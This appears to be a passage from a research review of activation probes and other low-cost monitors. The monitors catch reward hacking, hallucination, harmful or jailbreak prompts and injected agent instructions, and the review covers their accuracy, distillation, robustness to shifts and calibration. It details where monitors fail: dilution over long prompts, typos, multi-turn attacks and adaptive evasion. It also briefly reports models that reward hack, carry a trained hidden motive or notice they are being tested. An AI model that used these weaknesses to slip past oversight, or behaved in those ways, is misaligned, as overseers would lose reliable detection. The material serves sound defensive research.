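Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a classifier on SAE features without labelling individual answers. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, they fine-tuned one version on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained the classifier to tell the two versions apart. On new versions fine-tuned on a mixture of the two kinds of data, the classifier's predictions matched GPT-4o's labels for the answers with an F1 of 0.76 to 0.95. The classifier may have learned other differences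 between the versions, such as writing style. Because GPT-4o's labels were treated as correct, the experiment can't show whether an SAE-based monitor is better or worse than a separate model.

### How fair are the comparisons?

In most of the comparisons that probes win easily, the other classifier is a general model with no training on the task. Its score depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the share of hidden malicious instructions that a prompted model caught ranged from 11% to 93% across four wordings of the same request. The false positive rate also rose, from 1.4% to 18.9%, so changing the wording partly had the effect of changing the decision threshold. McKenzie and colleagues reduced this problem by trying four prompt templates on development data and ranking cases by the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers.

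GPT-5.4-mini scored 51.5% and 53.0% on the two reasoning tasks, little better than guessing, probably for a similar reason. GPT-5.4, which labelled the examples for these tasks, was told to mark only obvious, meaningless loops as repetitive and to ignore mild hesitation. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini to count any noticeable repetition. The probes learned GPT-5.4's narrower standard from almost 5,000 examples.

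When the separate model has also been trained for the job, the probe's advantage shrinks or disappears. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same synthetic messages they used to train the probes, and it was among the best monitors by AUC. A fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B did worse than the probes, possibly because the team had not tuned its training enough. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tested a probe with 12.6 million weights on BeaverTails, a set of harmful and harmless answers. The probe reached an F1 of 82.7, compared with 84.4 and 86.7 for two guard models of about 7 billion weights and 71.8 for a third. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a guard model that specialised in plainly harmful requests caught 97.4% of them, while the probe caught 64.7% at a similar false positive rate. The probe was ahead by 30.6 points on jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

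Small test sets make many of the narrower results uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had 200 test examples for each reasoning task, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 500 unsafe prompts, the margin at 78% is about 3.6 points. Most of the differences between Speculative Probing and MultiMax are smaller than that. On the two larger Qwen models, Speculative Probing's leads of more than 30 points over GPT-5.4-mini on the reasoning tasks are far too large to be due to chance, but training was least equal in those comparisons.

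Even a large test set contains its labeller's errors. McKenzie and colleagues checked 20 conversations from each dataset by hand. Two people agreed with each other on 78% of them and with GPT-4o on 87%, so GPT-4o's labels are reasonable but far from certain. Jiang and colleagues found 97% agreement in an audit of 305 attempts, although the one human auditor had help from a language model. Their labeller also saw an automatic comparison of the original and edited test files, and some of the 22 code features come from the same comparison. Part of the classifier's high score may therefore come from using the same information as the labeller.

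When one model labels both the training and the test data, a probe gets credit for copying that model's mistakes. A guard model that correctly judged a case the labeling model got wrong would be marked wrong. Dropping the unclear cases, as McKenzie and colleagues did, makes the labels more reliable but also removes the conversations on which monitors are most likely to disagree.

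## Experiments that distil slow checks into fast ones

In distillation, a slow check (the *teacher*) labels the examples used to train a fast check (the *student*). The student may learn the teacher's mistakes along with its correct judgements.

### Semantic entropy from a single answer

When a language model hasn't learned the answer to a question, it often produces a made-up one, which researchers call *hallucination*. One way to catch this is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A model that has learned the capital of France answers Paris each time, while one that hasn't might answer Naples, Rome and Berlin.

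*Semantic entropy* turns this disagreement into a number. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, calculated it in three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$.

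Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. If six answers share one meaning, three share another and one has a third, the entropy is 0.90. Generating the extra answers makes a request take five to ten times as much compute.

Kossen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the slow method's result from one answer. They first ran the slow method on 2,000 questions (1,000 when the answers were full sentences) and labelled each question as high or low entropy. The probe predicts this label from a single token's activations in five neighbouring layers. On Llama-2-7B, the probe uses 20,480 multiplications per answer.

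Labelling 2,000 questions takes as much compute as running the slow method on 2,000 live requests, so an operator who would otherwise run it on every request saves that much compute almost immediately. Nobody has to check whether the answers are true. But the labels describe one model's uncertainty, so a new model requires new labels as well as a new probe.

The probe distinguished high from low entropy with an AUC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the highest scores were on a set of biomedical questions, probably because many of them had yes-or-no answers. Such answers leave little room for disagreement, so the probe could do well just by recognising the type of question.

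Another test gave better evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. When each trivia question came with a passage containing its answer, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although its training data had included no such passages. The probe can also run before the model starts to answer, though it is then slightly less accurate.

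The probe was worse than the slow method at finding wrong answers. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which applies the idea to answers based on retrieved documents, cites earlier work for a precision loss of about 10%. The entropy probes were also compared with probes trained directly on whether each answer was correct. Both did about equally well on datasets like their training data, but the entropy probes were ahead by 2.2 to 10.5 points of AUC on unfamiliar datasets. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on correctness may learn which subjects the model is bad at, which doesn't help with a new set of questions.

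### What newer hallucination probes have added

One improvement is to label with a teacher that needs less compute. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy equally well with 41% fewer sampled answers on average, or about six instead of ten. Generating six extra answers per request would still take a lot of compute in live use.

Other work tries to locate the errors within an answer. A long biography may contain one false date among many true statements, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show where the error is. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes on labels for individual entities, such as names and dates. The probes score every token as the model writes.

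A label covers several tokens, and most of them may be correct. If "born in 2002" is false, perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. Training that treats all the tokens alike would teach the probe to flag "born in" as well. The study therefore adds a second training term that depends only on the highest-scoring token in the phrase, so a high score on "02" is enough to satisfy it.

The same study tests probes that come with small trainable additions to the monitored model's weights. These additions change the activations and can change the model's replies, so training penalises changes to its behaviour. An operator would have to serve the altered model or run each text through it separately, which gives up part of the saving. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) does not change the model. It replaces the linear probe with a small neural network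 and reports better detection of false entities.

The student's running time is rarely a problem. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), generating the answer took 4.33 seconds and the probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, adding at most about 0.15%. The labels were *weak*, meaning easy to produce but noisy, which the study gives as one reason true and hallucinated answers only partly separated in the activations.

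These studies use different datasets and definitions of hallucination, so their scores don't show which method is best. *OpenHalDet* (2026) should make comparison easier, because it runs text-based and activation-based detectors on the same generated answers.

### Retraining only the last layer

A linear probe is the smallest possible student model. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic also tried a larger student as a cheaper substitute for a separate guard model, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds about 25% to running costs. The team instead reused the monitored model's lower layers and retrained only a copy of its last layer.

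The server runs the prompt through the model as usual. The retrained copy of the last layer then takes the activations from the layer below and generates an answer to a short added question about whether the dialogue was harmful. The original last layer still produces the reply, so the classifier can't affect it.

The training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The test included about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of which came from people attacking an earlier Anthropic system. The accuracy measure was a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the lower rates. The team compared each method with separate classifiers of several sizes.

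| Method | Added computation, as a share of the monitored model's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe on each token, with a running average | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Similar to a classifier costing 25% |

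The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' dimensions confidential. The 0.1% figure is a high estimate, since a linear probe at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B adds about 0.00001%. The 4.25% figure seems to combine 3% for the added question with 1.25% for the retrained layer, which would be one layer's share of an 80-layer model.

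Retraining more than one layer gave no clear improvement. The team tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, and the results varied no more than they did between repeated runs. Most of the information the classifier needed was apparently already present just below the last layer, and a single layer was enough to use it.

The comparison may make the probes and the retrained layer look a little better than they are. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that the small separate classifiers might improve with more training data, or if they were distilled from a larger model. The human attackers had also targeted a different system, so the results don't show how the probes or the retrained layer would hold up against attacks aimed at them.

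### Soft labels and hard labels

Each of the 70,000 prompts had a *hard label*, either harmful or harmless, based on the instructions given to the model that wrote it. A teacher can instead give each prompt a *soft label*, its estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. In principle, soft labels contain more information because they separate borderline cases from obvious ones.

Hard and soft labels train the probe differently. If $s$ is the probe's score for an example and $y$ is the label, each training step changes $s$ in proportion to $y - \sigma(s)$. When the probe already gives a borderline example a probability of 0.6, a hard label of 1 keeps raising $s$, while a soft label of 0.6 leaves it unchanged.

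In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes trained on soft labels from the Claude Sonnet 4 classifier mentioned earlier with probes trained on hard labels from the pipeline that generated the data. The probes performed similarly. The paper reports this in a footnote without giving figures, so there may have been a small difference.

The probe trained on soft labels missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on roughly 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. This was close to the result for a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Its good performance did not depend on having a teacher.

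There are several possible reasons. The teacher had probably learned from the same kind of synthetic data, so its labels may have added little to the pipeline's. It may have been so confident about most examples that its soft labels were nearly the same as hard ones. Or the probe may have been too simple to use the extra information. This last explanation fits the team's finding that training on more than about a quarter of the data brought no improvement.

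Kossen and colleagues also tried soft labels made from the entropy scores and saw no improvement in early tests. So an operator who already has reliable labels can probably train a linear probe without a teacher. Distillation is more useful where labels don't exist, as with unreviewed real traffic, or where only the slow method can produce them, as with semantic entropy. Neither team tested whether soft labels help a larger student, such as a retrained layer.

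### Natural Language Autoencoders: a paragraph for every activation

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in ordinary sentences, so unlike probes they don't need a label chosen in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them from two copies of the monitored model. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

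The team first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which kept the descriptions readable. It then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can find things nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In a test described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated investigators tried to uncover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model.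 They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

But an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation would mean generating 500,000 tokens with a model as large as the one being monitored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider describing every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Their released NLAs for open models write descriptions of about 130 tokens, which would still total 130,000 tokens for the 1,000-token conversation.

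Describing only some of the tokens can miss short passages. The team looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test by using the NLA to describe 50 randomly chosen tokens from each response. In one test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation, but the NLA detected this less often than simply reading the text did, because the 50 tokens had mostly missed the short passage where the model mentioned it.

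### Has anyone distilled an NLA into a probe?

The closest published attempt seems to be a tool for choosing which tokens to describe. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four datasets. Another language model judged whether each description mentioned the threat under investigation, such as an instruction hidden in a document. The team then trained a small classifier to predict these judgements.

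This classifier uses no activations, only a token's position in the conversation and whether it belongs to the user's message, the reply or the formatting between them. Even so, on three of the four datasets, describing the 5% of tokens it ranked highest kept 95.8% of the success rate from describing all of them. For a 1,000-token conversation, that means 50 descriptions and about 6,500 generated tokens, 20 times fewer than describing every token but still far more computation than a probe needs.

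A full distillation would also train a probe on the activations to predict the judge's answer. Labelling 100,000 activations would take about 13 million generated tokens, but the trained probe would then need only one weighted sum per token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list a different approach as future work, in which the reconstructor would turn a written description directly into a probe.

Either kind of probe would depend on the descriptions being accurate, and they often contain false details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a released NLA's reconstructor could pick the right description over a wrong one. It did so in all 320 comparisons when the wrong description came from a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when it was the right description with one claim made false. With 35 cases of the second kind, that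 is not clearly better than guessing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than specific details. An NLA might therefore provide usable labels for a probe for "this text concerns weapons", but probably not for one for "the user has already bought the materials".

### Does the student repeat the teacher's mistakes?

A student that usually agrees with its teacher may be more or less accurate than the teacher. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 50 cases out of 1,000 and the student agrees with it on 950. If the 50 disagreements are exactly the teacher's errors, the student makes no mistakes. If they all fall on cases the teacher got right, the student makes 100. Researchers need labels that come from neither the teacher nor the student to distinguish these outcomes.

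Consistent errors in the teacher's labels matter more than random ones, which partly cancel out over many examples. A model that has learned a false date may repeat it in all ten answers, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. The teacher then labels the case as low entropy, and the probe learns not to flag such cases. More training data of the same kind would only reinforce this error.

A teacher model can also miss information that the student could have learned to use without it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about activations, failed to detect particular concepts even when a linear probe could recover them from the same activations. A probe trained on the oracle's answers would learn to ignore information that it would have learned to use from an ordinary labelled dataset.

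There is less evidence in misuse monitoring that students copy their teachers' errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers correlated more closely with each other than with their probe's scores. This suggests that the probe was not simply reproducing what a text classifier does. But neither classifier was the probe's teacher, so the comparison doesn't measure inherited errors directly.

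The other worry is that a student works only on data like the teacher's examples. Torrielli and colleagues' classifier, for example, does well partly because each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, and an attacker could put it somewhere else. Harmful-request probes may have a similar weakness. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), harmful and harmless prompts in most datasets use such different words that a classifier with access only to the text does almost as well as a probe. A student trained on these datasets could learn to detect little more than keywords.

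Generating more of the same data may not help. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compared probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and failures to follow instructions. It concludes that the amount of data each probe needs depends on the range of cases the data must cover, not on how hard the concept is.

Still, a student can generalize beyond its training data. The entropy probes did better on unfamiliar questions than probes trained on the truth. Anthropic's retrained last layer fitted examples like its training data noticeably worse than fully retrained classifiers that were equally accurate on the harder test. An operator who chose between them by their fit to the training labels would have rejected the retrained layer, which needs less compute, and gained no accuracy on the harder test.

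After training, an operator can keep running the teacher on a small random sample of live traffic. For semantic entropy, checking 1,000 requests a day would take 10,000 extra answers, which is little for a service with millions of requests. A rise in disagreements between teacher and student would show that the traffic had moved away from the training data. This comparison would miss errors that the two share, so people would also need to check some of the cases where they agree.

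## Stress tests: how cheap monitors fail when inputs change

A probe learns from a limited set of examples, but live traffic soon includes prompts that are longer, messier or differently worded. Researchers call this difference a *distribution shift*. Kramár and colleagues tested many probes on several shifts at once, as part of Google's work on monitors for its Gemini models.

### The Gemini study

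The probes had to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. For example, a programmer who wants code checked for weaknesses may use the same words as an attacker looking for weaknesses to exploit.

The training data were almost all short prompts: 1,928 attacks and 1,206 ordinary requests, plus 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. For each design, the team used a separate validation set of short prompts to pick the best training run and its threshold. The test covered nine kinds of prompt, which fall into three groups:

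- Two sets contain ordinary requests. The short ones are coding questions from a different Google product than the training prompts. The long ones average more than 900,000 tokens, because the team added whole code repositories to coding questions.
- Two sets contain harmless security questions, either single questions or conversations that resemble a gradual attack but never become one.
- Five sets contain attacks: short, multi-turn and long ones, and two sets of disguised ones. In the long prompts, the harmful request comes before, after or in between the repositories.

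To compare probes on a single number, the team used a weighted error,

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on test set $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and 5 for missed attacks. Ordinary requests get the largest weight because nearly all traffic is ordinary.

The published test errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated weights. Ordinary requests then carry 88% of the total weight, so a probe can miss almost every long attack and still have a weighted error of 6.18%. With the stated weights, its error would be 12.3%.

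### Why averaging fails on long prompts

In the invented example from earlier, ordinary tokens score −1, suspicious ones score +4, and the probe flags a prompt if its mean score is above 0. Suppose a harmful request has 20 suspicious tokens. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the mean is +1 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of a million tokens, the mean is −0.9999, so the probe misses it. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because this mean is only 0.0001 above that of a prompt with no suspicious tokens, and harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than that.

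An attention probe can give suspicious tokens more weight, but a long enough prompt still dilutes them. If each suspicious token gets 400 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 suspicious tokens in a 1,000-token prompt have 89% of the total weight and the score is about +3.5. In a million-token prompt, the same 20 have 0.8% of the weight and the score is −0.96. A probe trained on short prompts is unlikely to learn the much larger weights that long ones require.

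Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum, which doesn't shrink as harmless text is added. Let $y_j$ be the activation for token $j$ after a small neural network has processed it. Each of $H$ heads has its own learned weights $v_h$, and the probe adds up the heads' highest scores:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h^\top y_j$$

But a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 1,000-token prompt sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a harmless million-token prompt does so 63% of the time.

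The other design, the maximum of rolling means, requires high scores close together. For a single head, it averages the harm scores $v_j$ over a window of $w$ tokens, using learned relevance weights $\alpha_j$, and keeps the highest average:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

The default window is 10 tokens. If all the weights are 1, this is the moving window from earlier, which gave the harmless prompt with one stray word a score of −0.5 and raised no alarm. But the window only helps if the stray word's weight is moderate. With a weight of 5, a word that scores +4 among nine ordinary tokens gives $(20 - 9)/14 = 0.79$ and sets off an alarm.

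### What the new designs gained and lost

The table gives percentage error rates for some of the methods. "Running average" is a linear probe that outputs the highest value of a running average, and the last row is a language model given written instructions.

| Method | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
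| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, running average | 13.55 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 2.95 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 7.76 | 0.4 | 30.50 | 5.17 | 5.35 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.14 | 0.0 | 20.85 | 7.61 | 38.14 |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 1.23 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 2.64 |
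| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 2.04 |

The two averaging probes almost never flagged a long prompt, harmful or not. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged four out of five ordinary long prompts. The rolling-means probe avoided both extremes, and the team selected it for further experiments. A variant that uses MultiMax's rule after training had a slightly lower error, but its results varied more between training runs.

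No method was best on every shift. The running average missed the fewest multi-turn attacks in the table, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms every language model, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error in their own results, with either set of weights. The selected probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. (Passing its uncertain cases to Flash reduced the error further.)

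Small differences between the better probes mean little. The miss rates for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, where 3.03% would be seven misses and 1.73% would be four. The team also chose which probe to highlight after seeing the test results, so that probe's score may be slightly inflated. The gap between the selected probe and the linear mean is much too large for either problem to explain.

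Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, cutting the attention probe's miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much. The rolling-means probe and a design from AlphaEvolve had nearly the same weighted error after training only on short prompts. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the system keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at maximum-based probes without being given one, although some of its feedback came from long prompts.

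The threshold matters as much as the design for some of these errors. In an earlier version of the analysis, the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 when choosing thresholds. The selected design then flagged 0.37% of ordinary long prompts but missed 9.96% of long attacks.

### When a maximum is the wrong choice

The best way to combine token scores depends on what the label describes. A false claim can take up just one sentence of a long answer, so using the maximum score helps detect it. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), hallucination detectors that used the maximum beat those that used the mean in all six tests on long answers. On one model, the lead grew from 8.1 points of AUC at 256 tokens to 12.1 at 1,024, but the prompts and the share of false answers also changed, so length may not fully explain the increase. But for McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, the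 plain mean was among the best rules.

Taking the maximum score also makes it easier for a single technical term to set off an alarm. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in conversations about biology and chemistry, where experts and attackers use the same terms. Its probe averages the scores in 16-token windows, then takes the mean of the eight highest window scores. Training also penalises uneven window scores in harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes.

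The new method reportedly improved the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55%. The gains in chemistry were smaller. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of AUC that emphasises low false positive rates rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, and repeated runs of the new method varied by about 2.6 points.

Neighbouring windows overlap, so using eight of them does not guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence. One alarming word falls into 16 windows and can fill all eight places by itself. The rule alone can't prevent this, though the penalty during training may prevent some cases.

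### New wording and typing errors

Better pooling cannot help a probe that has learned the wrong pattern. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the same sets, but detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful collections.

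To find out what the probes had learned, the team asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had mostly learned how people phrase harmful requests in those datasets.

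This test is hard to pass with a poor training set. If all the harmful examples come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, a probe can tell them apart by recognising the source. Kramár and colleagues reduced this risk by including harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

Training on more varied data helps but doesn't remove the problem. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes for malicious prompts on 168,440 examples from 29 datasets. On new examples from the same datasets, a linear probe on the last token of the user's message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The team then left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it. In the seven tests that included both malicious and harmless prompts, the average detection rate fell to 38.9%, even though the team reset the threshold for each test.

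Ordinary typing errors did less damage. When an average of 3.3 characters per message were changed, mostly near the end, the last-token probe caught 85.4% instead of 97.4%. Its AUC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993, so an operator who looked only at AUC would have missed the problem. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same token did not help.

Using more tokens helped. Probes that combined scores from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. But when David and colleagues put an error in every second word, attention and MultiMax probes lost nearly 4 points, and a probe that took a plain average lost 16.8 because the errors affected so many of the tokens it averaged.

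An operator who wants to keep a last-token probe has two other options. Training on examples with typing errors reduced the original 12-point loss to 3.7 points. Adding a short fixed text after the message and applying the probe at the end of that text reduced it to 0.6. The added text also improved performance on unfamiliar datasets, but only from 38.9% to 47.2%.

### When the model changes

Updating the monitored model can also change the activations that a prompt produces. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, then tested the same probes on updated versions of those models. *Quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUC by 5 points or more in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

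The damage depended heavily on the task. Across all the updates, 57% of tests on probes that detect personal information showed a drop of this size, compared with 8% of tests on probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

Duan fixed all 111 cases that needed repair by realigning the activations from after fine-tuning with those from before, without any new labels. The information was still in the activations, but fine-tuning had moved it away from the direction that the probe used. An operator should therefore retest probes after every fine-tuning run, but may not have to retrain them.

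### Setting a threshold from a few harmless cases

Even a probe that ranks cases well needs a threshold, which operators usually choose by looking at the probe's scores on harmless examples. With few examples, the threshold can be badly wrong. If an operator has 20 harmless cases and sets the threshold at their highest score, none of them will set off an alarm. But a threshold with a true false positive rate of 10% would also produce no alarms on 20 harmless cases 12% of the time.

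Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a rule that takes this uncertainty into account. The operator first chooses a *false-alarm budget* $\alpha$, the highest acceptable false positive rate, and then:

1. Collects $m$ independent harmless cases that the probe has not trained on, and sorts their scores from highest to lowest.
2. Considers each score as a possible threshold. For the $r$-th highest, the true false positive rate is below the 95th percentile of a $\text{Beta}(r, m - r + 1)$ distribution with at least 95% confidence.
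3. Picks the lowest threshold for which this upper limit is within the budget.
4. Raises no alarms at all if no score qualifies.

With 100 harmless cases and a budget of 10%, the rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which gives an upper limit of 8.9% on the share of harmless cases that score above it. Setting the threshold so that 10% of the sample exceeds it would mean using the tenth- or eleventh-highest score, with no allowance for chance variation in the sample.

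For the highest score to qualify, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $m$ cases must be at most 5% when the true rate equals the budget. This requires

$$(1 - \alpha)^m \le 0.05$$

which means at least 29 harmless cases for a budget of 10% and 59 for a budget of 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, which is closer to what a public service needs.

The cases must also use the same unit as the operator's alarm count. An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, may try the same task several times. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of an alarm and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one. If the alarms always coincide, the chance stays at 5%. Data on single attempts can't distinguish these possibilities, so Gao calibrates on the highest score from all the harmless attempts at a task.

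### Where the guarantee failed

Gao applied the rule to four existing datasets, including AgentDojo, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in the results of their tools. A probe on the agent's activations predicted whether it would follow them, and each case consisted of ten attempts. With a budget of 10%, harmless attempts set off alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.67%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more such cases would have been less than 0.2%.

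The guarantee failed because it covers only cases like those used for calibration, and the test used different tasks. Calibrating on more examples of the old tasks would make the threshold more precise for those tasks, but it would not extend the guarantee to new ones.

With a budget of 5%, the probe failed differently on the same dataset. It raised no false alarms but caught only 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent followed a malicious instruction. A version that used the average activation caught none, despite an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts. The scores of harmful and harmless cases overlapped too much at the top of the range for any strict threshold to work, so the operator needs a better probe.

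On a dataset of web tasks, Gao had only 23 harmless calibration cases, fewer than either budget requires, so the rule abstained and the monitor could not raise an alarm. Its false positive rate was therefore zero. More harmless cases would solve this but might reveal one of the other two problems.

A threshold can also be stricter than necessary. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, a monitor that combined a probe with a text classifier was allowed to flag up to 5% of harmless inputs but flagged only 0.7%, and it caught 64% of the high-stakes ones. A lower threshold would probably have caught more, but with only 69 harmless cases, the operator had little evidence to justify one.

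### What better data and pooling have not fixed

Attacks spread over several turns remain hard to detect. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 26% of them and flagged 11% of the harmless conversations that resembled them. Pooling can find a harmful passage in a long prompt, but in a gradual attack each message may look harmless alone. The training data had only 41 such attacks, and it is unclear how much adding more would help.

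Long expert conversations cause a related problem. The probe from He and colleagues still produced false alarms when a legitimate discussion used technical terms throughout. Requiring evidence from several windows doesn't help there, because the terms appear in many windows of the harmless conversation. The probe has to infer what the person wants to do before it has seen the rest of the conversation.

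Deliberate evasion is the least solved of these problems. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the monitor. An operator can add past failures to the training set, but the attacker can then adapt to the new probe. The calibration rule does not protect against evasion either, because it depends on live cases resembling past ones and covers only false alarms, not missed attacks.

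## Measurements inside serving software: delay, throughput and memory

A check that needs little arithmetic can still halve a server's throughput if it interrupts how the server runs the model. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes instruments that continuously measure a model's attention during live service. On Qwen2.5-7B with one GPU, a straightforward version cut throughput by 52.8%. A redesigned version that measured only one of the model's 28 layers cut it by 0.94%, which is within the noise of the test.

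### How a serving engine runs a model

vLLM (Kwon et al.) and SGLang are two of the leading open-source serving engines. They use several techniques to keep the GPU busy, and each technique makes activations harder to read.

In *continuous batching*, the engine forms a new batch before every pass through the model, so a request can join as soon as another finishes. One pass might combine 300 tokens from a new prompt with one new token from each of 60 replies in progress. The engine puts them in one table with a row per token, so a monitor needs a record of which rows belong to which request. *Chunked prefill* splits a long prompt over several passes, so a monitor that averages over the prompt has to store a partial result between passes.

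*Prefix caching* can reduce the number of tokens a monitor reads. Many requests start with the same system prompt, so the engine keeps the KV cache for that text and skips those tokens next time, leaving no activations to read for them. The system in *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which enforces probe verdicts inside vLLM, avoids this problem by reading only the prompt's last token, which vLLM always computes. A monitor that reads every token needs another solution, such as storing its running totals alongside the cached text.

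The biggest obstacle is the *CUDA graph*. Generating a token takes many short GPU jobs, and *Foundry* (2026) explains that having the CPU start each one adds significant delay. So the engine records the whole sequence during a dummy pass at startup and replays it with a single command. It makes a separate recording for each batch size, according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026). A recording fixes the jobs, the sizes of their inputs and the memory addresses they use, and no Python code runs during a replay.

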